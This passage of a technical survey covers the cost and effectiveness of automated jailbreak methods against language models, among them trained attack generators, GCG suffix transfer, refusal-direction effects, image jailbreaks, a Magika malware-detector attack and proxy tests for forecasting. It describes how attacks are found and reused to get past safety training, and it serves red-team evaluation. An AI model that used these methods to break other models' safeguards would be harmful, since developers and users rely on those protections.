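When Hu and colleagues gave three attack methods the same number of tokens, their own succeeded on 98.0% of requests to GPT-4o, compared with 86.5% for AutoDAN-Turbo and 39.0% for PAIR. AutoDAN-Turbo and PAIR both refine their prompts step by step, and the result fits Beyer's finding that many iterative attacks gain more from extra attempts than from better prompts.

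The scored prompts can then serve as training data. Hu and colleagues trained the attacker to prefer high-scoring prompts to low-scoring ones, using nine of the 14 harm categories in a published policy. They counted a prompt as successful only if all five replies to it were harmful. The attacker's average success rate on Llama 3.1 8B across all 14 categories rose from 21.1% to 56.2%. It also rose in the five categories left out of training, although training on too many examples reduced that gain.

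### Reusing attacks without training a generator

A tester can also save work by recording which attacks succeed and using that record to choose later ones. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that takes a request or a broad risk category as input. One agent reads research papers and adds new attacks to a library. Another chooses attacks for each test case, using a memory of which combinations worked on similar cases and how many queries they took. The system adds new results to this memory but doesn't change any model's weights.

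The table gives the results on Llama 3.1 70B, counting calls to any language model.

| Method | Success rate | Calls per request | Set-up calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 60% | 26 | 0 |
| AutoRedTeamer | 82% | 14 | 82 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 67% | 8 | 60,000 |

Zhou and colleagues report a 46% reduction in computing, which matches the drop from 26 calls to 14. AutoRedTeamer saves enough calls relative to PAIR to make up for its set-up calls after seven requests, while AutoDAN-Turbo needs about 3,300 requests, though calls are only a rough measure of computing. AutoRedTeamer wasn't the strongest attack on every model. On GPT-4o, it succeeded on 69% of requests, compared with 76% for AutoDAN-Turbo.

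#### Sharing one attack across many requests

*Comparative Analysis of Automated Red Teaming in LLMs* (Martignago, Pagliuso Neto and Miers, 2026) compared three methods of attacking Llama 3.1 8B. All three were tested on the same 18 HarmBench requests, with up to 500 iterations per request and the same final judge. AttnGCG is a variant of GCG that searches separately for each request. GPTFuzzer repeatedly rewrites a pool of templates and tries each new one on every request. PAPILLON also rewrites templates, but tailors them to one request at a time.

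| Method | Requests broken | Time | Queries to target | Paid tokens | API fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnGCG | 1 of 18 | 6 h 26 min | not counted | none | none |
| GPTFuzzer | 15 of 18 | 3 h 9 min | 9,000 | 988,160 | $0.47 |
| PAPILLON | 4 of 18 | 5 h 47 min | 6,600 | 3,788,181 | $2.70 |

GPTFuzzer sent the target more queries than PAPILLON but paid for far fewer rewrites, about 500 compared with 9,033, because it used each template for all 18 requests. The fees are small compared with the cost of the hardware. At $2 per GPU-hour, the total is about 45 cents per broken request for GPTFuzzer, $3.60 for PAPILLON and $13 for AttnGCG.

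GPTFuzzer also started with 25 templates written by people, while PAPILLON started with none. The gap between 15 successes and 4 is too large to be chance, but the templates may explain as much of it as the sharing does. The difference in rewriting costs follows more directly from the design.

#### Learning which combinations work

*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* describes a method that learns which requests and tactics work well together. It draws on about 50,000 harmful requests and 13,000 tactics that other researchers collected from the internet, which form far too many pairs to test them all. A bandit algorithm chooses the next pair, balancing choices that have worked before against uncertain ones. It uses a tiny neural network, with about 2,200 weights, to predict each pair's chance of success and how uncertain that prediction is. An ordinary attacker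 model then writes the prompt, and the result updates the network.

The experiment compared random pairs with two bandit algorithms, a cautious one that explored more and an aggressive one that mostly repeated what worked. Each method made 10,000 attempts on Llama 3 70B. The last column assumes 110 GPU-hours per run, the middle of the reported range.

| Choice of pairs | Successes | Distinct requests broken | GPU-minutes per distinct request |
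|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 876 | 864 | 7.6 |
| Cautious bandit | 1,552 | 1,321 | 5.0 |
| Aggressive bandit | 4,500 | 1,052 | 6.3 |

The aggressive bandit had five times as many successes as random choice but succeeded on only 22% more distinct requests. The cautious bandit is the better choice for a tester who wants to know how many kinds of harm a model will help with, even though its success rate is only a third as high.

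### Generators that repeat a few tricks

Training that rewards only success has the same problem, but more severely. Once a generator finds a trick that works, writing close copies of it is the easiest way to earn more reward. A tester may then run 1,000 attacks that all probe the same weakness, and patching it would make the model look safe.

These repeats are hard to count. The usual method turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates the average distance between pairs. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *CoFiBreak* that this measure mostly reflects the prompts' topics. In one test, prompts with the same request but different strategies had an average similarity of 0.65, compared with 0.35 for prompts with the same strategy but different requests. A generator that puts every request into the same template therefore looks diverse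 as long as the requests differ.

One way to correct a diversity score based on distances between prompt embeddings is to first remove the part of each embedding that identifies the request. This correction lowered the score of ADV-LLM, an attack generator, from 0.30 to 0.004. ADV-LLM got Llama 3.1 8B to comply with 93.8% of requests within ten attempts, but apparently used almost the same prompt each time.

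Hu and colleagues measure coverage as the share of harm categories in which more than 10% of the generated prompts are distinct successes. They measure diversity as the average number of topics among up to 1,000 successful prompts in a category. A generator that uses one trick on many topics could do well on this diversity score and badly on the score in *CoFiBreak*, so a tester needs both to know whether an attack explores different harms and different weaknesses.

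Removing near-duplicates from the training data increased the number of topics at a modest cost in success:

| Generator | Categories covered | Average success rate | Topics per category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9 of 14 | 21.1% | 196 |
| Trained on successful prompts | 13 of 14 | 56.2% | 182 |
| Trained with near-duplicates removed | 12 of 14 | 52.5% | 346 |

Hu and colleagues also score how closely the prompts resemble those of real users, which matters to developers who want to estimate how often ordinary use goes wrong. Training for this resemblance lowered the success rate too, from 56.2% to 50.9% in the strongest version.

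Song and colleagues instead add a reward for strategies and wording that differ from the generator's other attempts. They give it only to attacks that work, because otherwise the generator can earn it by writing unusual prompts that fail. When they removed this condition in a small test, diversity rose from 0.26 to 0.32, but success on the first attempt fell from 66.7% to 41.3%.

With the condition in place, their generator succeeded on 98.8% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B within ten attempts, with a diversity score of 0.36. The strongest earlier generator succeeded on 97.1%, with a score of 0.17. So more variety does not have to reduce success, at least up to a point. But when Song and colleagues roughly doubled the weight of the diversity rewards, success within five attempts fell from 93.3% to 73.3%.

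The extra reward added about $24 in API fees to each training run but did not increase the time needed to write an attack, which was 0.05 seconds. Crescendo, an attack that builds up over a conversation, took 2.6 seconds and 11 model calls.

Results were less consistent in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026). A reward for diversity slightly lowered attack success on the kinds of request used in training and raised it on other kinds. With some settings, the reward made training collapse.

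### Optimising for the judge's mistakes

A generator learns to produce whatever attacks the judge rewards, including those it rewards by mistake. Limbach and colleagues rejected one judge because it counted empty replies as successes, and two others because they rated gibberish as harmful. If they had used either of those two to train a generator against the model with circuit breakers, which often replies in gibberish, the generator could have become very good at eliciting gibberish instead of harmful replies.

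This can happen even with a better judge. On the model with circuit breakers, IHO's success rate was 72% when scored by the judge used in training, compared with 25% for the untrained generator, a gain of 47 percentage points. With HarmBench's judge, the rates were 60% and 50%, a gain of only 10 points. On a model with a different kind of adversarial training, the gains were similar under the two judges, at 22 and 20 points. Some of the disagreement may be legitimate, because the training judge also gives credit for detailed, convincing replies. When a human reader checked the replies, both success rates fell, but IHO still did better than the untrained generator.

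A generator can also raise its average score by making milder requests. When Limbach and colleagues trained PAIR's attacker model on the same target, the average harm score on the training requests rose from 0.07 to 0.31, but the success rate fell. They suspect that the attacker had learned to make milder requests, which often receive partial credit but rarely score high enough to count as successes. Testers can detect this by scoring the final attacks with a judge not used in training and checking that the replies still answer the original request.

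### When the target changes

A developer who patches the target can make a generator obsolete before it has produced enough attacks to justify the cost of training it. Hu and colleagues simulated this by training the target to refuse earlier attacks, then retraining the generator on the updated target. Even with retraining, the generator's success rate fell from 48.4% to 39.4% after two rounds. It still did much better than the untrained version, whose success rate fell from 21.1% to 13.7%.

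Each round of retraining also takes compute. In the earlier example, a tester who trains a new generator after every patch and runs 300 requests uses 203 GPU-hours each time, compared with 144 for searching, so the generator never saves compute. If updating the old generator takes only 50 GPU-hours, it uses less compute than searching once there are more than about 106 requests per patch. A tester therefore needs to know how often the target changes, as well as how many requests there are.

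*Red-TTT* (2026) also updates the attacker's weights during the attack on each request. With 120 samples per request, this raised the average success rate to 72.4%, from 55.9% for a baseline that only drew more samples. The updates add computation to every request, which a generator is meant to avoid. A tester could limit this by using them only on requests for which the unmodified generator fails to produce a successful attack.

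## Reusing attacks on other models

An attack transfers when it works on a model other than the one it was found on. A tester can do the compute-heavy search on a surrogate model that they can run freely, then send the resulting prompts to the target. This is the only way for outsiders to use a token-search attack such as GCG on commercial models, because they don't have the weights it needs.

By the earlier estimates, a 250-step GCG search on a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 45,800 TFLOPs. Trying the finished prompt on another model of the same size and judging the reply takes less than a thousandth of that compute.

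The researchers who introduced GCG in 2023 searched for adversarial prompts using two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) reports that their prompts succeeded over 85% of the time on GPT-3.5 and over 45% of the time on GPT-4 and Claude 1. Those models are now more than three years old, and later experiments have had much less consistent results.

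### A small surrogate and a larger target

Ehghaghi and colleagues used Qwen2.5-0.5B as a surrogate to find GCG strings, then tried the strings on Qwen3-8B, which stood in for a closed model. (They name a different surrogate, a version of Tulu 3 8B, when describing the set-up, but give Qwen2.5-0.5B in all their results, tables and graphs.) The surrogate has a sixteenth as many parameters as the target, so each search step takes about a sixteenth as much computing as it would on the target.

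GCG succeeded on 99% of the HarmBench requests against the surrogate within ten steps, but the strings it found succeeded on only 15% against Qwen3-8B. On a second set of 100 requests, they succeeded on 6%. The success rate rose over the first few steps and then levelled off. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that the quality of the strings and the robustness of the target limit the success rate, and that more computing would not raise that limit.

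Ten steps are too few to establish that. GCG replaces one token per step, so ten steps can change at most half of a 20-token string. The surrogate may also have been too easy to break. In the paper's general procedure, the search stops as soon as the attack succeeds on a request, and the operation counts imply that the attack succeeded on half of the requests to the surrogate within about two steps. If the transferred strings came from searches that stopped this early, allowing more steps could not have improved most of them. A longer search on a more robust surrogate might level off much higher.

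Results for Qwen3-4B, a smaller model from the same family as the target, roughly indicate what the tester gives up. A direct GCG attack on that model succeeded on 36% of requests within ten steps, and the template attack succeeded on 86%. Transfer increased risk about five times as much per TFLOP as the direct GCG attack, but templates need no surrogate model.

### Why attacks transfer

Researchers have proposed three main reasons why one input can break several models. The models may have learned from similar data, they may represent text in similar ways internally, or they may have learned to refuse in similar ways.

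#### Shared training data

Models trained on similar data tend to give similar outputs for the same input, even if they work differently inside. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, use a simple case to explain why this would make attacks transfer. One network computes

f(x) = w · φ(x),

where φ(x) is its internal representation of the input x, a list of H numbers, and w gives the weight of each number in the output. A second network rotates the representation and adjusts its weights to match, so it computes exactly the same function. An attacker who changes the input causes the same error in both. An attacker who instead changes the first network's representation directly will find that the same change points in the wrong direction in the second. If the rotation is random, the change is as likely to reduce the second network's error as to increase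 it, and the average size of its effect, relative to the first network, is about

√(2 / (πH)).

With 4,096 numbers in the representation, that is about 1.2%.

Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern in ten image classifiers that differed only in the random seed used in training. Pixel attacks found on one classifier worked about as well, or slightly less well, on the others. Attacks on the internal layers mostly failed to transfer. This fits the explanation, but the classifiers shared an architecture as well as training data, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the data.

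#### Similar internal representations

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, compared 20 open models with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. They used 10,000 harmless prompts to measure how similarly two models represent text. For each prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts that each model represents most similarly to it. The similarity score is the number of prompts that appear in both models' lists, divided by the number that appear in at least one. If two lists of 100 share 60 prompts, the score is 60 / 140, or 0.43.

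The team then collected ten replies from every model to each of 10,329 jailbreak prompts. When two models were very similar, a jailbreak's strength on one was always a good predictor of whether it would work on the other. It was also a good predictor for some pairs that were not similar, so similarity can't fully explain the result.

To test whether similarity causes transfer, Angell and colleagues trained surrogates to imitate a target's replies to 52,000 harmless requests. They also trained each surrogate on its own refusals to keep it refusing harmful requests. In one of three pairs, the similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks found on the surrogates transferred better after this training in all three pairs, although the surrogates had never seen the target's reply to a harmful request. Angell and colleagues take this as evidence that flaws in safety training alone don't explain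 transfer. But this training makes both the surrogate's outputs and its representations more similar to the target's, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two matters.

Attacks made of internal vectors instead of tokens provide better evidence that representations matter for transfer. Gupta and colleagues found that these attacks mostly failed to transfer between independently developed language models but often transferred between 13 versions of one Llama model, which all had almost identical representations.

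#### Similar safety training

A model's internal state differs between requests it treats as harmful and those it treats as harmless. Researchers subtract the average state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones to get the "refusal direction". Adding this direction to the model's state makes it more likely to refuse, and subtracting it has the opposite effect.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, generated 10,000 GCG strings on each of four open models and measured how far each string pushed the model away from refusal. Strings that pushed harder were more likely to work on requests they had not been made for. A one-standard-deviation increase in the push multiplied the odds of success by about 35 on Llama 2 and 3.6 on Llama 3.2.

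If several models learned to refuse in similar ways, a string that suppresses refusal in one might do so in the others. This explanation has the least direct support of the three. Most of the evidence concerns transfer between requests on a single model. The team tested transfer between models on only one pair, and did not compare models with similar safety training to models with different safety training.

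In the one pair, strings found on Llama 3.2, which was harder to jailbreak, transferred better to Qwen2.5 than strings found on Qwen2.5 did to Llama 3.2. This suggests that testers should search on a surrogate at least as robust as the target, whereas the surrogate in the Qwen3-8B experiment was very easy to break. A more robust surrogate would take longer to attack, which would reduce the saving.

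### Images that broke only one model

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested whether an image that jailbreaks one vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input, also jailbreaks others. They had good reason to expect this, because attacks on image classifiers transfer between models, as do text jailbreaks. They tested more than 40 open models, many of which differed in only one respect, such as the training data or the part that processes images.

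The images always jailbroke the models they were made for but had little or no effect on any other model, even one that shared the same language model or image-processing part. Making one image that jailbroke eight models at once took about as many steps as attacking one model, but that image didn't work on models outside the group.

Attacks transferred only between nearly identical models. When copies of one model were given some extra training data, an image found on the original raised the harmfulness score of the copies' replies from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the original. Further training on the same data also weakened transfer, and an image found on a model after one pass through its training data had almost no effect after three. Attacking eight models closely related to the target at the same time produced strong transfer, except to a target trained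 in two stages instead of one.

Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that transferable images are impossible. Gupta and colleagues later proposed that the images failed to transfer because each model learns its own way of converting a picture into internal vectors for the language model. An adversarial image therefore behaves like an attack on one model's internal representation. To test this, they made text jailbreaks for 16 models from the same collection, attacking two at a time. Some of these jailbreaks worked on every request when used on models they had not been made for, while others had no effect. A tester who tried only images would have concluded that the models shared few weaknesses.

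### Attacking Gmail's malware detector

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) examines the transfer of attacks to Gmail's malware detection system, which uses a model called Magika to identify a file's type and send the file to a scanner that specialises in it. If Magika gets the type wrong, the file may go to a scanner that can't recognise the malware it contains.

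Google had published Magika's weights, and Gmail was using the same version, so an attacker had white-box access to part of a production system. Changing 13 bytes was enough to make Magika misclassify 90% of files while keeping the files usable. With Google's permission, researchers also got a malicious file past all of Gmail's defences, though only under conditions that would make the attack less practical.

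The team then tested how much it would help to keep the production weights secret. They attacked a retrained copy that differed from the target only in the randomness of its training. With ten changed bytes, the attack transferred to the target 35% of the time, compared with a 90% success rate when the attacker had the exact weights. Searching on several retrained copies at once closed most of that gap. This had not worked with the vision-language models, and it probably worked here because the copies were so similar to the target.

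Adversarial training against changes of 15 bytes reduced Magika's accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to below 90%, so Nasr and colleagues instead scrambled each file with a secret key before the model read it. This makes it much harder for an attacker to train a close copy. Even with 512 surrogates, the attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Google has deployed this defence in Gmail. Someone who obtained the production weights and the key could still attack the model directly, and the team doesn't know whether the method would work for more complex tasks. The defence also prevents outside testers from learning how robust Gmail's model is by testing the public version.

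### Building a renewable test set

Testers can also choose attacks by how well they transfer to other models. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) ran four existing attacks on four open development models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using the 200 standard HarmBench requests. They pooled the resulting prompts, counted how many of the four models each prompt broke, and kept the 500 with the highest counts. They then tested these prompts on models not used in the selection.

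This rule favours prompts that work broadly, so it can leave out some requests entirely. The team therefore also tried choosing the best prompts for each request in turn, and a combination of the two rules. The table shows results on ten held-out models. The last column gives the share of model pairs whose success rates differed clearly enough to rank them.

| How the prompts were chosen | Average success rate | Requests covered | Pairs ranked |
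|---|---|---|---|
| At random from the pool | 53.1% | 95% | 86.7% |
| Most development models broken | 81.8% | 77.5% | 71.1% |
| Best for each request | 73.3% | 100% | 84.4% |
| Combination | 80.3% | 100% | 75.6% |

The plain HarmBench requests succeeded 18.4% of the time. Choosing the prompts that broke the most development models raised the success rate by almost 29 percentage points compared with choosing at random, and required no new search. But a set that breaks nearly every model is less useful for ranking them. A tester who wants to compare models might prefer the third rule, which covers every request and ranks more pairs of models.

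Zhang and colleagues write that the success rate was above 60% on every held-out model, but they list only 7.0% for a version of Llama 3 8B trained with circuit breakers. If this was one of the ten models, the average for the other nine was about 90%.

Once the set exists, testing a new model takes little compute. Getting and judging 500 replies from a 7-billion-parameter target takes about 17,800 TFLOPs, less than half as much as one 250-step GCG search for a single request. Every model also gets the same prompts, so comparisons are fairer than they would be with a separate search for each model.

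#### How fixed sets age

Zhang and colleagues argue that fixed test sets become less useful as models learn to refuse most of the prompts, or as the prompts end up in training data. They don't measure how quickly this happens. Keeping the set private helps only partly, since anyone who tests a commercial model through its API sends the prompts to the developer.

Training a model on the attack prompts may teach it to recognise them without making it much more robust. Suppose a set of prompts succeeds on 80% of requests with one version of a model and 5% with the next, while a new set built in the same way succeeds on 60% with the new version. The attack success rate has then fallen by about 20 percentage points, rather than the 75 measured with the old set. Some gain in robustness is plausible, because Hu and colleagues found that training a model to refuse earlier attacks also made new ones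 less successful. Testers need a new set to distinguish that gain from recognition of the old prompts.

Jailbreak Distillation makes new sets easy to produce. A second set that shared no prompts with the first ranked the ten models almost identically, with only four of the 45 pairs in a different order. But a new set made from the same attacks and development models may still contain the same kinds of trick, and developers can train against those too. To keep the test useful, the tester has to add new attacks and newer development models, which means paying for more searches.

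### Why a failed transfer proves little

A transferred attack that succeeds proves a weakness in the target. If it fails, the target may still be vulnerable to other inputs, as with any fixed list of prompts. The success rate of transferred attacks is therefore a minimum, because searching for attacks directly on the target might find more.

How much a failure should reassure the tester depends on how well the attacks transfer. Say that a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a full search would break the target on a given request, and that a transferred attack works on 15% of the requests that a full search would break. After a failure, the chance that the target is vulnerable is still

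(0.5 × 0.85) / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5) = 46%.

If the transferred attack worked on 80% of such requests, a failure would lower the chance to 17%. A set of prompts that breaks most models is therefore much more informative when it fails, as long as the developer hasn't trained on it.

A direct attack may succeed even when reused prompts mostly fail. The Jailbreak Distillation prompts worked on only 7% of requests to Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, but the attack generator that Limbach and colleagues trained against such a model worked on 72%, though with up to 512 attempts per request.

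A tester with a limited budget can try transferred attacks first and run the full search only on the requests where those fail. At 0.48 GPU-hours per search, full searches on 300 requests would take 144 GPU-hours. That would fall to 122 GPU-hours if transferred attacks succeeded on 15% of the requests, and to 29 if they succeeded on 80%.

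## Predicting the results of expensive attacks from cheap tests

A proxy test is a cheap test whose result predicts the result of an expensive attack. A tester can use one to learn which of several models is easiest to break, without breaking any of them, if it ranks the models in the same order as the attack would. A proxy test can be useful even if it almost never succeeds, as long as the models that do slightly worse on it also do worse under the expensive attack.

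### Three cheap tests and a six-attack ensemble

Beyer and colleagues ran three cheap tests on the 33 open models that they had attacked with their expensive ensemble, using the same 300 harmful requests:

- plain requests, with no attack
- a pre-written start to the reply, where the tester supplies a few opening words that agree to help and the model continues from there
- an embedding-space attack, which changes the vectors that represent tokens inside the model instead of the tokens themselves.

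The embedding-space attack works much like PGD on images. Embedding vectors, like pixels, can change by tiny amounts, so the tester can follow the gradient instead of searching slowly over tokens. The resulting vectors usually match no real text, so nobody could type the attack into a chat window. The tester also needs the model's weights.

The table shows how well each test predicted the ensemble's results for models from six families. The last column converts Kendall's τ, a second measure in the study, into the share of model pairs that the test put in the right order, ignoring ties. Random guessing would put 50% of pairs in the right order.

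| Cheap test | Seconds per request | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 1 | 0.94 | about 92% |
| Pre-written start | 1 | 0.79 | about 81% |
| Embedding-space attack | 5 | 0.90 | about 87% |

The simplest test, sending plain requests, was the best predictor. Sending 300 of them to all 33 models would take less than three GPU-hours, or about $5.50 at $2 an hour, compared with 4,760 GPU-hours for the ensemble. But plain requests generally succeeded less than 5% of the time, except on models that the ensemble broke almost every time.

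#### Order and size

Rank correlation measures whether two tests put the models in the same order. Linear correlation measures whether the results lie close to a straight line. Take five invented models:

| Model | Plain requests | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3% | 20% |
| B | 1% | 45% |
| C | 2% | 70% |
| D | 4% | 90% |
| E | 40% | 100% |

The models are in the same order in both columns, so the rank correlation is 1. The linear correlation is only 0.66, because the first four models differ by less than 4 points on plain requests but by 70 points under attack.

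The real results followed the same pattern. Among variants of Llama 3 8B, plain requests ranked the models at least as well as the other two tests did, but their results had a linear correlation of only 0.62 with the ensemble's. The highest linear correlation that Beyer and colleagues highlight is 0.87, apparently for the embedding-space attack. A tester can therefore use plain requests to predict which of two models the ensemble will break more often, but not how often it will break either of them.

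#### Why plain requests need more than 50 prompts

With fewer than 50 prompts, the embedding-space attack ranked the models better than plain requests did. The reason is that a small test often finds no successes at all. If a model complies with 2% of plain requests, the chance of seeing none is

0.98^20 = 67% with 20 prompts, 0.98^50 = 36% with 50, and 0.98^300 = 0.2% with 300.

A tester who sends 20 prompts will usually record a 0% success rate for this model and for one ten times more robust. More robust models need more prompts, and at a true rate of 0.1%, even a test of 300 prompts has a 74% chance of producing no successes.

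#### What the study leaves open

The models were small; the largest, Phi-4, had 14 billion parameters. Many were variants of a few base models, such as Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, so they provide less independent evidence than 33 unrelated models would. Some had little safety training, and any reasonable test can distinguish them from the most robust models. The ranking may be much less reliable among models of similar robustness.

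The proxies also predict the success of only these six attacks, not of attacks adapted to a particular defence. The team attacked the models without the filters that surround a commercial model.

### When no plain request works

A developer can train a model, or a filter in front of it, to stop every plain harmful request. The proxy test then gives 0% for every model with such a defence, regardless of how well it resists disguised requests. This has already happened with commercial models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro did equally well on FAR.AI's plain requests, but random search found universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro and not for GPT-5.6 Sol.

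Repeated sampling can restore some of the differences. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 plain harmful requests to several open models and counted how many requests got at least one harmful reply.

| Model | One reply | 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
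| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With one reply, the four models failed on five, five, three and one of the requests, which is too few failures to rank them. With 10,000 replies, the differences are large, but some may come from the judge's false alarms, which also add up.

This is no longer a cheap test, however. By the earlier estimates, 10,000 replies take about three-quarters as much compute as a 250-step GCG search. Angell and colleagues reduce the number of replies with importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal states away from refusal, sample k replies from that version, and correct for the shift:

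estimated probability = (1/k) × Σ h(x) × P_target(x) / P_unsafe(x).

Here h(x) is 1 if the judge calls reply x harmful and 0 if not, and the fraction is the original model's probability of writing x divided by the unsafe version's. Suppose the original model gives one harmful reply once in 10,000 times and the unsafe version gives it half the time. Each appearance counts as 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, the reply appears about 250 times, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or one in 10,000. Someone who drew 500 replies from the original model would have a 95% chance of never seeing it.

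The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, but it requires the model's weights. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) change the weights instead of the internal states and estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion, on models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. Both methods estimate how often a model fails on a given prompt. Neither experiment tests whether those probabilities also predict the success of a strong attack.

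#### Comparing a model with ones already tested

Another kind of proxy uses what a model writes as well as whether it refuses. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) sent the same prompts to 82 models and turned each reply into an embedding. Their method predicts a new model's attack success rate from the rates of tested models whose replies to the same prompts have similar embeddings.

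The full test had 2,622 prompts. With 50 of them, about 2%, a combination of this method and the directly measured success rate identified the most vulnerable quarter of models with a score of 0.94. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a method finds the vulnerable models and flags few others. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives about 0.25. With 50 prompts, direct measurement had 84% of the weight in the combination. Comparison with other models helped most when the tester sent five prompts or fewer.

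Harmless prompts predicted vulnerability about as well as a typical category of harmful ones. That could help with models that refuse every harmful request, since their replies to harmless ones still differ. But the method predicts success on a fixed set of single prompts, and it may have no data from similar models to use when a model has a new type of safeguard.

### From a small attack budget to a large one

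A tester can also run the expensive attack itself for a short time and extrapolate. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, found that attack success rises smoothly with the attacker's compute. If ρ is the success rate and κ the compute, the results lie close to a straight line in this form:

log(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = a × log(κ) + b.

The fraction ρ / (1 − ρ) is the odds of success, and a and b come from fitting the line to the results. If a is 0.5, multiplying the compute by 100 multiplies the odds by 10. An attack that succeeds 1% of the time (odds of 1 to 99) would then succeed 9% of the time with 100 times the compute and 50% of the time with 10,000 times, so testing only at the first compute budget would greatly understate the risk from larger attacks.

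Most of the experiments attacked classifiers, such as spam filters built from language models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. The trend held before and after adversarial training, though the training made attacks much harder. On one spam task, an attack using a millionth of the model's pretraining compute succeeded half the time before adversarial training and less than 10% of the time after a little training. The slope a differed between tasks and models, so a tester has to measure it for each.

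Howe and colleagues fitted these lines to describe results they already had. A harder test is to predict results that were left out of the fit, as Feng and colleagues did for repeated attempts. Besides predicting success rates, their formula estimates how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a chosen rate τ:

N = n × ((1 − ASR@n) / (1 − τ))^(1/α).

With a success rate of 60% after 100 attempts and α = 0.4, reaching 95% would take 100 × 8^2.5, or about 18,000 attempts. In three experiments that started from 200 attempts per request, the formula predicted that reaching 95% would take 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. The predictions of success rates were still fairly accurate with fewer requests. Using 40 requests instead of 159 raised the average error from 1.7 to 2.9 percentage points.

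Both formulas need some successes. If the short attack never succeeds, the odds are zero, so their logarithm is undefined and there is no line to extend. Both also assume that the attacker continues with the same method. A better attack follows a new line, and the old one may be of very little use in predicting it.

### From a small test to millions of users

Jailbreaks that fail in a test of 1,000 prompts may still succeed when people send 100,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) predicts such successes from each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to that prompt shows the unwanted behaviour. Two prompts may both get refusals when tried once, but one with a probability of one in a thousand is much more worrying than one with a probability of one in a billion.

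The forecast concerns the worst prompts. Let p(n) be the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, suggests that

−log p(n) = C × n^(−k)

for large n. Jones and colleagues fit C and k to the ten highest probabilities in the test. The formula is easier to follow with powers of ten, because each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the exponent by the same factor. In this invented example the factor is 0.6, and the tester has measured only the first two rows.

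| Number of prompts | Probability for the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10^−5 = 0.001% |
| 100 | 10^−3 = 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 10^−1.8 = 1.6% |
| 10,000 | 10^−1.08 = 8% |
| 100,000 | 10^−0.65 = 22% |

With a factor of 0.7, the last figure would be 9%. Since the fit uses only ten prompts, errors of this kind are hard to avoid.

A developer may care more about the chance of at least one failure anywhere, which is

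1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n)

when each prompt gets one reply. A million prompts that each fail once in a million times have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure, although no single prompt looks dangerous.

#### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiment used requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance, and the team used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst of up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when predicting from 900 prompts to 90,000.

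The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler statistical model. They were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, 34% of the time, while the simpler model's were too low 72% of the time.

To save computing, Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful text for each substance, which leaves out every other harmful reply. In a smaller experiment, they sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword that indicated a harmful reply. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt's probability of producing such a reply would exceed 50%. Importance sampling could now reduce the computing needed to estimate these probabilities directly when the tester has the model's weights.

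None of the forecasts covered more than about three orders of magnitude. A forecast from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones would cover six. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend that far but lacked the resources to check. They also drew the test prompts and the later ones from the same source, so they did not test the method against attackers who change their prompts in response to refusals.

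In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI forecast how often a new model would behave badly after release. They took conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply and counted the bad replies. The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000, for a behaviour that occurred 35.2 times per 100,000 after release.

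The study also compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, which had made earlier models misbehave. When the rate of some misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 92% of cases and the difficult prompts in 54%. A hard test can therefore be a poor proxy for ordinary use. However, for GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as with the previous model.

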